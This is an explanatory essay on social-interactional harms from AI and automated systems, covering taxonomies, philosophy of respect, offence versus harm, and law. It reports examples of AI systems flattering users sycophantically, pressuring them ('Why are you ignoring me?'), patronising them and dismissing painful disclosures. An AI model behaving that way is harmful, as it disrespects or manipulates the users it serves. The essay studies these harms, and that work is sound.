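# Social-interactional harms: when AI and automated systems leave people feeling disrespected, judged or offended

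## What are social-interactional harms, and how do they differ from informational and physical ones?

Social-interactional harms are harms caused by the way a machine treats a person. Researchers in human-computer interaction and AI ethics study them, and they often arise from ordinary events. For example, a fitness watch might end the day with the message "You took 0 steps today! Well done!" A wearer who spent the day in bed with a fever may feel mocked, even though the count is correct, no private data has leaked, and the watch has caused no physical injury.

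The message is an example from Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024), in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?* They look for harm in what a system says or does, or fails to say or do, in a particular conversation or over a longer relationship, and they judge it by how the person feels treated. A social-interactional harm is therefore one that a system causes by how it treats a person, for instance by making them feel disrespected, judged or offended.

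The definition doesn't specify how bad the feeling has to be. In the paper, a direct harm is anything that causes "a negative experience". Alberts's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Designing Social Actors* (2024), requires "overall damaging effects" on a person's wellbeing or self-image. A flash of irritation at a self-checkout would count as a harm under the paper's wording but not the thesis's, so a count of these harms could be very high or rather low depending on which definition is used.

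### Social actors, pragmatics and face

In this literature, a social actor is a system that people experience as someone addressing them, whatever they believe about its inner workings. Alberts describes this as a matter of degree. Any designed object has some social meaning. For example, a cinema with narrow seats and no step-free entrance makes some visitors feel that they matter less. Once a device acts on its own, people also read meaning into what it does and when. A watch that buzzes with a fitness reminder just as its wearer bites into a pastry can feel like an attack, even if the wearer knows that the timing was chance. Social cues (humanlike features such as a name, a voice, the word "I" or an expression of feeling) strengthen the effect, because the message now seems to come from a speaker with an opinion. The definition requires only that people react this way to things they know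 to be machines; why they do so is a question for psychology.

Pragmatics is the part of meaning that depends on who says something, to whom, when and where. Philosophers of language distinguish a sentence, whose meaning stays the same wherever it appears, from an utterance, which is someone's use of that sentence on a particular occasion. "Well done" is a kind sentence, but it may be unkind when said to someone who has taken zero steps. *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) includes an annotation guide that contrasts two chatbot replies. The reply labelled impolite tells the patient "I see you're having trouble speaking right now" and asks for clearer speech. The reply labelled polite mentions a possible microphone problem and asks the patient to repeat the answer. Both make the same request, but the impolite one places the fault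 with the patient, who is being assessed for dementia at the time.

Face is the respect and standing a person expects others to uphold in an exchange. The sociologist Erving Goffman gave the word this sense in his 1955 essay "On Face-Work", where he described how people in company help one another to avoid embarrassment. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, in *Politeness* (1987), divided face into the wish to be approved of, which criticism threatens, and the wish to be left free to act, which orders threaten. They also proposed a rough sum for how serious such a threat is:

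W = D + P + R

Here D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the power the hearer has over the speaker, and R is how great an imposition their culture takes the act to be. The larger W is, the more politeness the speaker needs. These values are hard to assign when a machine is speaking. The owner of a smart speaker can unplug it, so P is large and a blunt order from the device is more serious. But the owner also asked for the reminders, which lowers R. Alberts and colleagues base their account on respect and psychological needs instead of face. The older idea of face is a useful addition because it includes the audience, which matters when, in one of their examples, a self-checkout shames a shopper in public for failing to scan an item properly.

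### Three classes of harm

Alberts and colleagues sort the harms by the route they take.

| Class | How the harm comes about | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm, overt | Language or behaviour that people typically find offensive | Slurs, name-calling, tactless remarks about someone's weaknesses |
| Direct harm, covert | Words that look neutral or kind but offend in context | Praise for zero steps, an abrupt change of topic, help nobody needed, patronising pity, the wrong gender |
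| Harmful influence on behaviour | The user acts on false information or gives in to pressure | Telling someone that a toxic plant is edible; "Why are you ignoring me?" |
| Collective (cumulative) harm | Exchanges add up, or undermine one another, over time | The same mistake after the user has corrected it; signs that earlier kind words were not truthful |

Covert harm is the hardest kind to filter, because the message may contain no word that a filter could reasonably block. Context can also make an insult harmless. Friends use insults as endearments, and a user might enjoy the same from a chatbot. The listener's history matters too. Alberts and colleagues point to women and older adults, many of whom have already heard a lot of patronising talk from other people.

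Cumulative harm can come from messages that are inoffensive on their own. In an example from Alberts, a user tells a conversational agent that her father has recently died, and the agent responds with what seems like care. A week later it reminds her of Father's Day and suggests gifts for her dad. The reminder hurts partly because it makes the agent seem not to have been listening in the earlier conversation. The thesis also includes slower processes, such as small criticisms, orders and unwanted help that wear down a person's confidence over months.

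The subject here is direct and cumulative harm. Harmful influence is a different problem because it works through what the person goes on to think or do. Misinformation can damage someone who feels well treated, and manipulation often succeeds because its target is enjoying the conversation. Better facts help against misinformation and limits on persuasion help against manipulation, but neither would have improved the watch's message. The two kinds of harm can overlap in a line such as "Why are you ignoring me?", which may pressure one user into opening the app and simply insult another.

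### One reminder, three failures

One product can fail in all of these ways. For example, a medication reminder with a speaker and a motorised pill dispenser might tell its owner to take two tablets instead of the prescribed one, which is an informational failure. The dispenser's drawer might snap shut on her fingers, which is a physical failure. The speaker might announce "You forgot again" in front of her dinner guests, which is a social-interactional failure. The labels refer to the source of the harm. The wrong dose may well injure her, but the failure is still informational because the injury results from the content of a message.

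| | Wrong dose | Injured hand | "You forgot again" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the content be false? | Here, yes | There is no content | No |
| Does the harm need a later event? | Yes, she must take the tablets | No | No, but earlier exchanges can make it worse |
| Do context and her own reading decide the harm? | Her medical situation does, her reading does not | Very little | To a large degree |
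| Who can observe it? | Anyone with the prescription | Anyone who sees the hand | She can; guests and logs show part of it |
| Can someone repair it? | Completely, if they catch it in time | As far as the hand heals | Partly, and a correction of fact does not help |

Informational harms don't always involve false statements, so falsity distinguishes these particular failures better than it distinguishes the types of harm. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) note that a system can hurt people by revealing true but sensitive information, such as a health diagnosis. Wednesday's announcement could be a harm of that sort, since it tells the guests about her medication, but it would be disrespectful even without a breach of privacy. If the guests were her children, who fill the dispenser every week, they would learn nothing, but the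 speaker would still have scolded her at her own table.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people find chatbots less respectful for reasons other than error. In a study of opinion discussions, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an objective chatbot persona with a baseline and two degrees of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Participants rated the objective persona 0.71 to 0.81 points lower on respect than the other three, on a five-point scale. These ratings measure perceived respect and provide little evidence about harm.

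The need for a later event matters in practice because many safeguards act before that event occurs. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) distinguishes risks that require some further action or condition before anyone comes to harm from harms that are intrinsic to the text. An owner who is told the wrong dose has time to read the label or ring a pharmacist before she overdoses, and a warning can prompt her to do so. She has no such time between hearing "You forgot again" and feeling embarrassed. Yet the embarrassment is not intrinsic to the text either, because the same three words might help her if she read them on her phone when she was alone.

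The limited evidence on how much people's interpretations differ is consistent. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants considered an AI that said demoralising things to a person who already felt low. Sixteen of them (57%) judged this to be bad behaviour, and some of the others thought that nobody should use an AI as a therapist at all. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a chatbot questioned people's choices, including a decision not to vote. Some participants found it playful, while others called its tone "snarky" or "rude". A designer therefore cannot identify the harm from the wording alone. But the harm is not purely a matter of individual reaction either, since more than half of the participants in the demoralising case reached the same judgement. Theories of respect address whether a slight can wrong someone who never notices it.

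Outside observers can see some of this harm. The Alzheimer's annotation guide and *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) both assume so. In the 2026 study, three to five people coded each conversation in a set donated by users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. Coders agreed reasonably well on harm. The median Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.78 for the harm categories where the researchers could calculate it. But the coders could find only hurt that had left a trace in the text. An owner who stops inviting people to dinner but says nothing to her pill dispenser leaves no such trace, and the device's log does not record that guests were present.

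A wrong answer can usually be remedied with the right one, but "You forgot again" may already be accurate. The system could apologise instead, but an apology can also go wrong. Alberts and colleagues hold that a system should say "sorry" only if it actually learns from the mistake, because expressing regret and then repeating the behaviour adds insincerity to the original offence. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared rote, explanatory and empathic chatbot apologies after a factual error, a biased answer and a fabrication. Those are mainly failures of content, where the chatbot can correct something in the same reply. In the dinner case, it also matters who receives the apology, because a private one on the owner's phone would not restore her standing with the people who heard the announcement.

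Real incidents often involve more than one of these harms. If the owner had taken her tablet, the announcement would be both a false statement and an undeserved reproach, and a correction would fix only the false statement. Alberts imagines a user who has told an agent about a severe shellfish allergy and later gets an enthusiastic recommendation for the lobster. The praise for the lobster may be accurate, but the recommendation endangers the user's life, and a user who survived the meal would also have reason to feel that the agent had not listened. Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, quote a woman who kept receiving advertisements for maternity clothes after a miscarriage and had no way to tell the app to stop. Some of the system's information about her was out of date, which is an informational fault, but her complaint was about being subjected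 to the result. In such cases, it helps to ask whether the person would still mind something about the incident if engineers fixed the facts.

### Where earlier taxonomies put them

By 2024, several long lists of what can go wrong with AI systems included offence, usually as part of some other problem. Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, described twenty-one risks of language models in six areas. They put insults and demeaning language under "toxic language", in the area of discrimination and exclusion. The fifth area, human-computer interaction harms, covers people who overestimate a humanlike system, people whose trust it exploits, and the stereotypes that a "female assistant" reinforces, but not users who are offended. The conference version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), kept the same risks and areas.

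Weidinger and colleagues do recognize that context matters, noting that a community can reclaim a slur and that the same factual statement may be sex education in one setting and profanity in another. But they start with words that seem suspect and ask when they might be acceptable, while the watch's message used words nobody would suspect.

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, used the 2022 taxonomy as the initial framework for its own classification. A later revision of the taxonomy by Weidinger and others, summarised in *Not My Voice!* (2024), has no area named for human-computer interaction but includes one for human autonomy and integrity. Judging by the headings, this shifts the emphasis further from manners towards manipulation.

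Shelby and colleagues come closer. They reviewed the computing literature on harm and grouped what they found into five types, three of which contain pieces of the present subject:

- Representational harms include demeaning and alienating social groups, for instance by casting a group as less deserving of respect.
- Quality-of-service harms include the alienation people feel when a product fails them because of who they are. Speech recognition is the standard case; one study in the review found word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers.
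- Interpersonal harms include distress and loss of dignity, under the heading of diminished health and wellbeing. The maternity advertisements are there.

All the hurt feelings are therefore included, but they are spread across different types, and the first two types apply to a person as a member of a group. The wearer of the watch belongs to no relevant group, so her harm would have to go under diminished wellbeing, a category that also includes collisions and incorrect health inferences.

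Alberts and colleagues cite this taxonomy as an example of the view that harms reside in language itself, which seems unfair. Shelby and colleagues write that harms emerge from the interplay of technical components and social dynamics, and the harm in the miscarriage example depends entirely on the circumstances of the person who sees the advertisement. Alberts makes a stronger complaint in the thesis, that taxonomies of language-model harm almost completely overlook covert harms.

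### What "helpful, honest, harmless" leaves out

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, proposed calling an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, which became a common standard for training chatbots. Alberts and colleagues also object to how developers use this standard, because they apply it to the content of an output alone and so miss the output's effect in a particular situation. "You forgot again" can meet all three criteria, since it helps with the task, is true and contains nothing toxic. Alberts and colleagues add that this problem mattered less when chatbots only answered questions, because the user chose the moment and the topic, which is no longer the case when a system starts an interaction unprompted.

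The original wording is more careful than the objection suggests. Askell and colleagues say that a harmless system should not be offensive "either directly or through subtext or bias", and that what counts as harmful depends on the query, the user, and the time and place. They say that a helpful system should show appropriate sensitivity and discretion. A fair reader could conclude that the watch's message failed both standards.

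The objection applies much more to their method than to their definition. People typed a request for help with a task, saw two responses and chose one, usually after being told to pick the more helpful and honest response. They were judging responses to their own requests, made at a time they chose. These comparisons can teach a model that one phrasing is ruder than another, but they leave out circumstances such as dinner guests being present, a death in the family the week before, or the same reminder being repeated for the fifth time.

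### Taxonomies of 2025 and 2026

Newer work has partly filled the gap, chiefly on time and relationships. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues of more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from Replika users. The study's six categories of harmful behaviour include verbal abuse and hate, and "relational transgression", which covers disregard for the user as well as infidelity. Disregard closely resembles what Alberts and colleagues call dismissive behaviour. But relational transgression presupposes a relationship with expectations to violate, which a companion app cultivates and a pill dispenser does not.

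Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, propose a class of safety concerns that exist because people have emotions. They distinguish harm from a single reply, a longer conversation and prolonged use, and argue that existing frameworks deal with such harms narrowly or not at all. They agree with Alberts that harm can accumulate. *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (2026) likewise draws on work about "harm creep", the gradual growth of harm as a relationship with a chatbot intensifies. Ifländer and colleagues' categories fit minor social-interactional harms less well. By single-turn harm they mean replies that provoke extreme emotion or a crisis, and they consider most of it already covered by content moderation. Praising someone for walking zero steps, for example, would not provoke a crisis, and a content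 moderator would allow it.

*Safety Nudges* (2026) takes a different approach, listing only what a reader can find in a transcript and deliberately leaving out anything that one conversation cannot establish. Three annotators applied its categories to 100 real chatbot conversations and raised 111 issues, of which only four went under "other". The categories therefore covered the problems annotators noticed well, but the test could not show whether they cover covert harm that annotators had no means of noticing, still less harm that builds up from one conversation to the next.

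Nguyen and colleagues' taxonomy is the most detailed of these. It has 35 categories of relational harm, defined as adverse outcomes that arise within or through a person's dealings with an AI companion. Excluding role-play, they found at least one such harm in 10.5% of 114 conversations. Several categories match what Alberts expects from cumulative harm. Undermined confidence appeared three times and damage to self-concept twice, each in a single user's transcript. But the categories describe what the user suffered, such as anger, distress or eroded trust, and none of the 22 that occurred in the data specifies what the system did to cause it. An insult and a server failure that made someone equally angry would therefore get the same label.

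The same exchange can be classified differently depending on whether the focus is the user's behaviour or the system's reply. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, a user told Replika about a spouse's infidelity, and the app replied by asking for the user's name. The user, furious, demanded that it pretend to be human for once. Nguyen and colleagues label this reaction "role adherence distress", one of fourteen user behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance. Their coders could also attach a harm label to the same turn if they saw grounds for one. The definition of Alberts and colleagues would instead apply to the app's reply, as a dismissive answer to a painful disclosure.

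## Can a machine that intends nothing disrespect someone, and is that a harm?

A friend who changes the subject when someone is distressed is dismissive because he has either chosen to do so or failed to pay attention when he should have. Replika had no opinion of its distressed user and could not have cared, so it may be a mistake to call its reply dismissive, or to speak of disrespect at all. Even if machines can disrespect people, a moment of feeling slighted may be too small to count as harm. Someone could hold either doubt without the other, for example by believing that a chatbot cannot disrespect people but can still hurt them.

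### Does disrespect need a mind?

Philosophers usually start from a distinction that Stephen Darwall drew in 1977. Appraisal respect means thinking well of someone for their character or conduct, and people can earn it or lose it. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to some fact about a person when deciding how to act. In its moral form, that fact is that they are a person, so everyone is owed this respect equally. The watch's "Well done!" sounds like appraisal respect, but the wearer's complaint is about recognition respect, because nobody who took her seriously would congratulate her on a day in bed.

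The moral form owes most to Immanuel Kant, who argued in 1785 that we must always treat people as ends and never merely as means. A patient can make use of a doctor, for example, but must not treat the doctor as if being useful were their only value. Alberts and colleagues take two demands from later readings of Kant, which are to leave people in control of their own choices and to avoid treating them as objects or lesser beings. For the second, they draw on the philosopher Adam Cureton's account of how people talk to disabled adults. Cureton's examples include using a baby voice, finishing someone's sentences, and lavishing insincere praise on a mediocre achievement, which is close to what the watch did.

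Critics of Kant object that respect for rational agency in the abstract ignores most of what matters about a particular person. *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (Seymour, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2022) reviews this objection and describes the philosopher Robin Dillon's alternative, "care respect", which involves responding to an individual's needs. Care respect better explains what went wrong with the watch, because the wearer's fever matters more here than her capacity for reason.

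Whether a machine could meet any of these standards depends on whether respect is a kind of behaviour or an attitude. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003), the word covers both. Drivers respect a speed limit whatever they think of it, and a virus can fail to respect a border. But most philosophers who write about respect for persons treat the attitude as primary. By their standard, a teenager who despises adults and charms a friend's parents to get the car is manipulating them rather than respecting them, however polite he is. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) similarly describes respect for persons as taking proper account of someone's personhood when deliberating about actions that might affect them. A watch doesn't deliberate, so it cannot respect its wearer in this sense.

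The watch may still disrespect her without contempt, because obliviousness is often enough. A waiter who never notices a customer slights her, even without having any view of her, because the waiter could and should have looked up. A parked car is just as oblivious, but nobody would accuse it of disrespect. Inattention is therefore disrespectful only when someone owed attention, and with a machine it is unclear who owed it.

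### The makers' attitude or the machine's conduct

Babushkina (2022), in *What does it mean for a robot to be respectful?*, argues that a robot cannot respect anyone, but it can be respectful if, and only if, its interactions reflect a respectful attitude among the humans who design and operate it. On this view, a robot's rudeness would come from the people behind it, much as it does with a rude sign on a shop door. This fits the way people already talk about rules and institutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of slavery, which is profoundly disrespectful although an institution has no feelings.

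Alberts and colleagues disagree, holding that how a user feels treated "carries its own moral weight" whether or not the system can intend offence. They think Babushkina's account suits machines that designers programmed to do specific things, but is less useful for language models, which produce new sentences that designers cannot fully control.

Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen (2019), in *Demands of Dignity in Robotic Care*, take a position in between. They argue that only moral agents have duties of respect, but that there are also norms about how things ought to be, which a robot can meet or fall short of. A care robot ought to treat residents with dignity in roughly the sense that a bridge ought to hold, and people have the duty to make sure it does.

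The scripted notification does little to settle the disagreement, because both sides could call it disrespectful and differ only over where the disrespect lies. Someone wrote a template with a gap for the number of steps and didn't consider how it would read if the number were zero. Babushkina could locate the disrespect in the team's lack of thought about people who cannot walk that day, while Alberts and colleagues could locate it in how the message treats the wearer.

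A generated sentence is a harder case for Babushkina's account. Suppose a woman calmly asks a chatbot to help her word an email to her landlord about a broken boiler, and the reply begins, "Take a deep breath. I can tell this is overwhelming for you." No designer wrote this, and nobody at the company has seen it. The account can still apply, because people chose the training data, rewarded certain tones of voice and decided how much testing was enough. If they knew that the model often talks down to calm users and released it anyway, the reply reflects their attitude much as the template did.

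But suppose the makers were careful and the chatbot produced the sentence anyway. Babushkina could say that the chatbot was respectful because respectful people made it, though that is hard to believe given the reply. Or she could say that the sentence failed to reflect its makers' attitude. In that case, the sentence itself shows that something went wrong, and the makers' attitude no longer determines whether the chatbot was respectful.

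Alberts and colleagues avoid this problem but have the opposite one. If the user's feelings settle everything, any sentence is disrespectful as soon as somebody takes it badly. Their definition of respectful treatment, behaviour that suggests a recognition of someone's personhood, offers a way out, because what behaviour suggests depends on shared conventions as well as on the listener. Telling a calm adult to breathe suggests that she has lost control, and most people would see this even if the woman with the boiler shrugged it off. A machine can therefore treat someone disrespectfully, because its conduct can have this meaning even though it cannot hold her in low regard. Whether anyone deserves blame is a separate question, which depends on what the people behind the machine could have foreseen.

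Some people object to the machine's role in the conversation more than to its wording. In *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026), one participant called it "very impolite and disrespectful" for an AI to question a human at all. Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) argue in *Missing the human in AI* that Replika risks dehumanising its users by inviting emotional engagement that it cannot return. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) argue in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* that chatbots lack the capacities that respect between persons requires, and that people who treat them as moral agents may offend against their own dignity. If that is right, making a chatbot more considerate could make the problem worse, because it would be easier to mistake for a moral agent. These objections apply to kind replies as much as to patronising ones, so they cannot explain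 why the boiler reply is worse than a plain draft of the email.

### Offence and harm since Mill

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others. This "harm principle" would be of little use if every annoyance counted as harm. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg therefore defined harm as a setback to an interest, meaning something a person has a stake in, such as health or freedom. He put disgust, embarrassment and affront in a separate group of experiences that are unpleasant but not necessarily harmful. Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, points out that offense has to be felt, whereas a person can be harmed without knowing it.

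Feinberg nevertheless thought the state could restrict serious offence. In *Offense to Others* (1985), he compared it to a nuisance such as a rancid smell or a piercing noise, which injures nobody but makes it hard to think about anything else. He asked readers to imagine riding a bus to an important appointment while other passengers eat vomit or mutilate a corpse. The rider's interests may not be harmed, but she loses control of her attention and cannot easily leave.

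Feinberg proposed several tests of how serious an offence is. The table applies them to the boiler reply.

| Test | What it asks | The boiler reply |
|---|---|---|
| Extent and intensity | How many people would react this way, and how strongly? | Many might find it patronising, most of them mildly |
| Duration | How long does the offence last? | A few seconds, unless similar remarks keep coming |
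| Avoidability | Could she escape it without much trouble? | She cannot avoid reading it, but she can then close the window |
| Consent | Did she knowingly accept the risk? | She started the conversation, but only to get help with an email |
| Unusual sensitivity | Does the offence depend on an unusually sensitive listener? | Mild irritation does not; real anguish probably would, and would get less weight |

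Feinberg then weighed the seriousness of the offence against the value of the conduct and the motive behind it. The boiler reply involves no malice, and the same words might steady someone who really was panicking, so this test would not justify a legal ban on it. But Feinberg was asking when the state may punish people. Changing how a chatbot replies punishes nobody, so a developer needs a much weaker reason to do it.

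The results are different for the pill dispenser that announces "You forgot again" to its owner's dinner guests. The announcement comes unprompted, night after night, in her own home. Feinberg thought a nuisance matters most in places people cannot reasonably be expected to leave. She could unplug the dispenser, but she would lose the reminders she relies on for her health.

The test of unusual sensitivity also works less well here than it did on the bus. It is fair to strangers because they cannot know what a fellow passenger finds unbearable. But if a user has told an agent that her father died and it then suggests Father's Day gifts, the agent already had the information needed to predict her reaction, even if that reaction is unusual among users in general.

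### Offended, wronged or worse off

Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) say in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* that most writing about the harms of algorithms doesn't define harm, and that the writers who do define it often confuse harms with wrongs. To wrong someone is to treat her in a way that is morally indefensible. Feinberg used "harm" in more than one sense. In his harm principle, according to Simpson, it means a setback that is also a wrong. Diberardino and colleagues use the word for a setback whether or not it is also a wrong.

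Their examples show that harming someone and wronging her can each happen without the other. Software that sets a radiation dose for cancer treatment damages the patient's body without wronging her. A hiring algorithm that rejects a qualified applicant because she belongs to a protected group wrongs her, even if she has happily accepted a job elsewhere and would never have taken this one.

The same is true of conversations. Someone who asks a chatbot to find the mistakes in her essay may be offended by an accurate list, but nobody has wronged her and she is better off. A bank's telephone assistant, on the other hand, might give simpler, shorter answers to callers with a regional accent. A caller who never hears the fuller answer would have no reason to feel offended, yet the bank would be treating her as less capable than its other customers.

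If recognition respect concerns how others treat a person, a slight can wrong someone who never notices it. *Offensive Conduct* (1990), a Rutgers University dissertation, supports this view because it defines offensive conduct as treating others without due consideration or respect, rather than as causing distress. The bank's caller has not suffered a direct social-interactional harm as Alberts and colleagues define it, because their definition requires a negative experience. Counting only users' complaints would also miss her case.

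A person can also be worse off because of treatment that nobody could fairly condemn. If the owner of the pill dispenser finds even well-worded reminders so humiliating that she stops taking her tablets, her health suffers. The manufacturer may have done nothing wrong, but it still has a reason to change the product.

The distinction between harming and wronging someone applies well to machines. An earthquake can harm people but cannot wrong them, as Diberardino and colleagues note, whereas shoddy construction and inadequate building codes can do both. On this analogy, the chatbot is the earthquake and the company is the builder, so a chatbot's remark can harm someone even if only the company could have wronged her.

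Diberardino and colleagues also say that offence is harmful only if it is reasonable, which depends partly on how easily people can get away from the cause and whether they sought it out. This condition seems misplaced, because an unreasonable reaction can still keep someone awake at night, which sets back an interest whether or not she should have been upset. Reasonableness is more useful for deciding whether anyone wronged her, and her past also matters to that question. In another of their examples, a medical AI gives a diagnosis without an explanation. This may not bother most patients, but for one who has already experienced discrimination in health care, it could reinforce a feeling of marginalisation or lead her to abandon the treatment.

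### From psychological needs to duties

Psychology gives some grounds for doubting Feinberg's view that people have no interest as such in not being offended, at least when the offence involves disrespect. According to Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's self-determination theory, people have three basic psychological needs: the sense of acting by their own choice (autonomy), of being capable (competence), and of being connected to and understood by others (relatedness). When social conditions fail to support these needs, people's motivation, performance and wellbeing suffer. Ryan and Deci believe this holds at all ages and in all cultures. If so, treatment that frustrates these needs sets back an interest in Feinberg's sense, and the offence is a sign of harm.

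It is uncertain how far this applies to machines. Researchers have tested the theory in settings such as therapy, health care and education, where how someone is treated depends on people who matter to them. A device that criticises its owner every evening for a year might affect her much as a critical carer would, but a single remark from a chatbot probably doesn't frustrate a basic need in any lasting way. Relatedness is a need for other people, so it is also unclear whether a machine's coldness can frustrate it.

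From the theory, together with ideas from Kant and from health care, Alberts and colleagues derive three duties:

- To affirm a person's sense of autonomy. The system should not manipulate her, act on her behalf without permission, or treat her as a demographic label.
- To affirm her sense of competence. The system should explain what bears on her choices, speak to her as a capable equal, and wait for her to ask before giving extra help.
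- To affirm her sense of self-worth. The system should take what she says seriously, remember the subjects that hurt her, and treat her as worth the same attention as anyone else.

The boiler reply violates the duty about competence, because the woman asked for help with an email and the reply tried to help with her breathing instead. The pill dispenser shows why Alberts and colleagues call these duties a starting point. Its reminders are help that the owner asked for once, perhaps months ago, and she may no longer want one tonight.

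The duties don't match the needs exactly. They replace relatedness with self-worth, which is less demanding for a machine. That seems wise, because a duty to make users feel connected would encourage the kind of bond that worries Monti and colleagues.

Facts about what people need create duties only when combined with a moral premise, such as that people shouldn't damage one another's wellbeing without a good reason. Few would reject this premise, and with it the duties follow. They fall on the people who build and deploy the system, since a chatbot cannot owe anyone anything.

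But duties based on wellbeing are weaker than Kant's, because they lapse when condescension does no damage. They also protect a person's sense of competence, which flattery can raise. A chatbot that tells a poor writer that her prose is brilliant may satisfy her need to feel competent while treating her as someone to keep happy. People may even mistake the flattery for respect, as the ratings in the opinion-discussion study suggest. Alberts and colleagues rule out manipulation and empty apologies, but the best reason for such rules is that people deserve honest treatment whether or not it makes them feel better. Psychology can explain why disrespect is often harmful, but we still need the older idea of people as ends to explain why disrespect is wrong even when it does no harm.

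### The case against taking offence seriously

A sceptic can accept all these distinctions and still think that designers should ignore most hurt feelings. Offence is subjective, since the same remark can amuse one user and insult another, and only the user can report it. A company that treats every report as harm lets the most easily offended users decide how the product talks to everyone else. Chatbots would become too cautious to tell people anything unwelcome, including things they need to hear.

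Researchers who name the slights people feel when using watches and self-checkouts may also create more offence. Simpson argues that laws against offensive conduct produce more of the offence they are supposed to prevent, because they signal that feelings of offence are important. Simpson distinguishes "raw" offence, an immediate feeling of aversion, from "processed" offence, which develops as a person thinks about what an event meant. Someone startled by a message may forget it within a minute or brood over it all evening, depending partly on whether the people around her consider such feelings important.

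The sceptic's most distinctive argument is that taking offence at a machine is irrational. In *Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?* (University of Belgrade Faculty of Law, 2025), Ahmet Bilal Aytekin argues that a speaker can insult someone only if they intend to cause offence, understand the words and are conscious. Aytekin says a language model meets none of these conditions, so anyone who takes its output as a genuine insult risks making a category mistake. People already make similar allowances for each other. Seymour and colleagues give the example of someone who hears an insulting remark from a person of a different cultural background and treats it as a mishap. A user who knows that nobody is speaking has even more reason to let an insulting remark go.

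The objection from subjectivity is the easiest to answer. Designers can ask whether an ordinary person in that situation would feel slighted, as courts do with many other kinds of conduct, so they don't have to believe either every complaint or none. Some cases will still be hard to decide, but the dinner-party announcement is a clear one.

Simpson's argument deserves more weight, although he offers no data and admits that it depends partly on empirical facts. It is mainly about law, which publicly declares that a feeling merits protection. If an engineer quietly rewrites the message for days with zero steps, wearers receive no such signal. Asking users in a pop-up after every conversation whether they felt disrespected is more likely to encourage the brooding that Simpson describes. His distinction also supports better design in one respect, because he says that raw offence can be prevented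 only by keeping people from meeting what triggers it.

Aytekin answers the charge of irrationality by concluding that people shouldn't be offended by the AI but are right to be offended by what its output represents. His reasons are that a slur carries its history whoever produces it, a biased model reproduces human prejudice, and some users deliberately use chatbots against other people. These reasons are convincing for slurs but less so for "Take a deep breath", which has no comparable history, so they leave offence at much covert harm undefended.

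Other replies apply to covert harm. Knowing that a machine intends nothing doesn't reliably prevent the reaction. Monti and colleagues knew that Replika produces text without intent, yet while testing it they kept wondering what it meant, and one of them briefly suspected it of sarcasm. If a reaction is predictable and easy to avoid, a designer has reason to avoid it even if it is a mistake, just as an architect might put a railing on a balcony that nobody could fall from. In some cases the reaction isn't a mistake. When the dinner guests hear "You forgot again", the owner fears the opinion of the guests, who do have minds. The sceptic's case is strongest where the user is alone, the remark is trivial, and a change would make the system less useful to others.

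### Insult and dignity in law

Legal rules that protect dignity often depend on what the offender intended. In a draft on intentional torts, the American Law Institute (2015) described offensive battery, in which one person's touch offends another's "reasonable sense of dignity". If a stranger on the subway means only to tap a woman on the shoulder but touches her breast because the train lurches, he should not be liable. American courts rarely compensate people for insulting words alone. German criminal law punishes insults, but only intentional ones. A chatbot has no intention for a court to examine, and it cannot pay damages or go to prison.

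Courts have begun to deal with offensive machine output, though mostly at the request of people outside the conversation. Aytekin mentions a Turkish court that blocked access after Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, generated insulting content about the country's president. A court can order a block without deciding whether software can insult someone. In the American case *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation because ChatGPT had told a journalist that he was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025. His complaint was about a false statement, so the case concerned informational harm.

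Harassment law may come closest to covering a machine's treatment of its own user, because it doesn't always require intent. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, unwanted conduct can be harassment if its purpose or effect is to violate someone's dignity. When judging the effect, a court must consider the person's perception, the circumstances, and whether it is reasonable for the conduct to have that effect. In principle, a customer could use this rule against a company whose voice assistant demeaned her because of her race, even if nobody at the company intended it. No court appears to have applied the rule to a machine's words. The conduct must also relate to a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability, so the feverish wearer of the watch would have no claim.

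## Why do people take a machine's words personally, and does a social role make it worse?

Most people who feel slighted by a watch or a chatbot know that it intended nothing. The best-known explanation for why they react anyway is that people automatically apply social rules to computers, without believing that computers have feelings. Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University proposed this in research they began in the early 1990s under the heading "computers are social actors".

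If a book's author phones a reader to ask how she liked it, she will probably be polite, but she may be more critical if somebody else asks. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) uses this example to illustrate its finding that people are polite in the same way to a computer that asks about itself.

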